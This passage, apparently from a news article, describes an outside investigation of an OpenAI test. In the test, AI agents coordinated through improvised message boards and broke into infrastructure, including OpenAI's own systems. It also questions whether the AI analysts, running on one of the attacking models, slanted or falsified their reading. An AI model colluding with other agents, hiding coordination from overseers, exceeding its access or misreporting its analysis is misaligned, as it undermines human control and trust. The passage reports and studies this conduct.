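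If OpenAI is right, developers partly taught these agents to cooperate, and different training might make them more suspicious of one another. OpenAI is now building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The habit may not be limited to its models, since Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards.

The agents' instructions seem to matter too. OpenAI ran the test without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. In a later test, it found that giving agents ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make them over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but in earlier experiments, small changes to a prompt could also greatly change how models treated one another.

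### How far to trust the account

OpenAI decided which events the investigators could examine. According to Wijk and colleagues, it set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore excluded the message boards in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators believe they flagged every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They accepted no payment except about $400,000 of free computing. They admit that some of their judgement calls took account of the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate.

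A more serious problem was that there was too much material for a small team to read in six days, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which could make those agents look kinder or better organised than they were. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

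The evidence about which agent wrote which message is fairly solid. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, their AI analysts matched 99 to agents whose records they had. The evidence about motives is weaker, because it depends on what the agents wrote while reasoning and on how another AI interpreted it. Outsiders also can't easily check it, since OpenAI let the investigators publish only thirty verbatim extracts from that reasoning.
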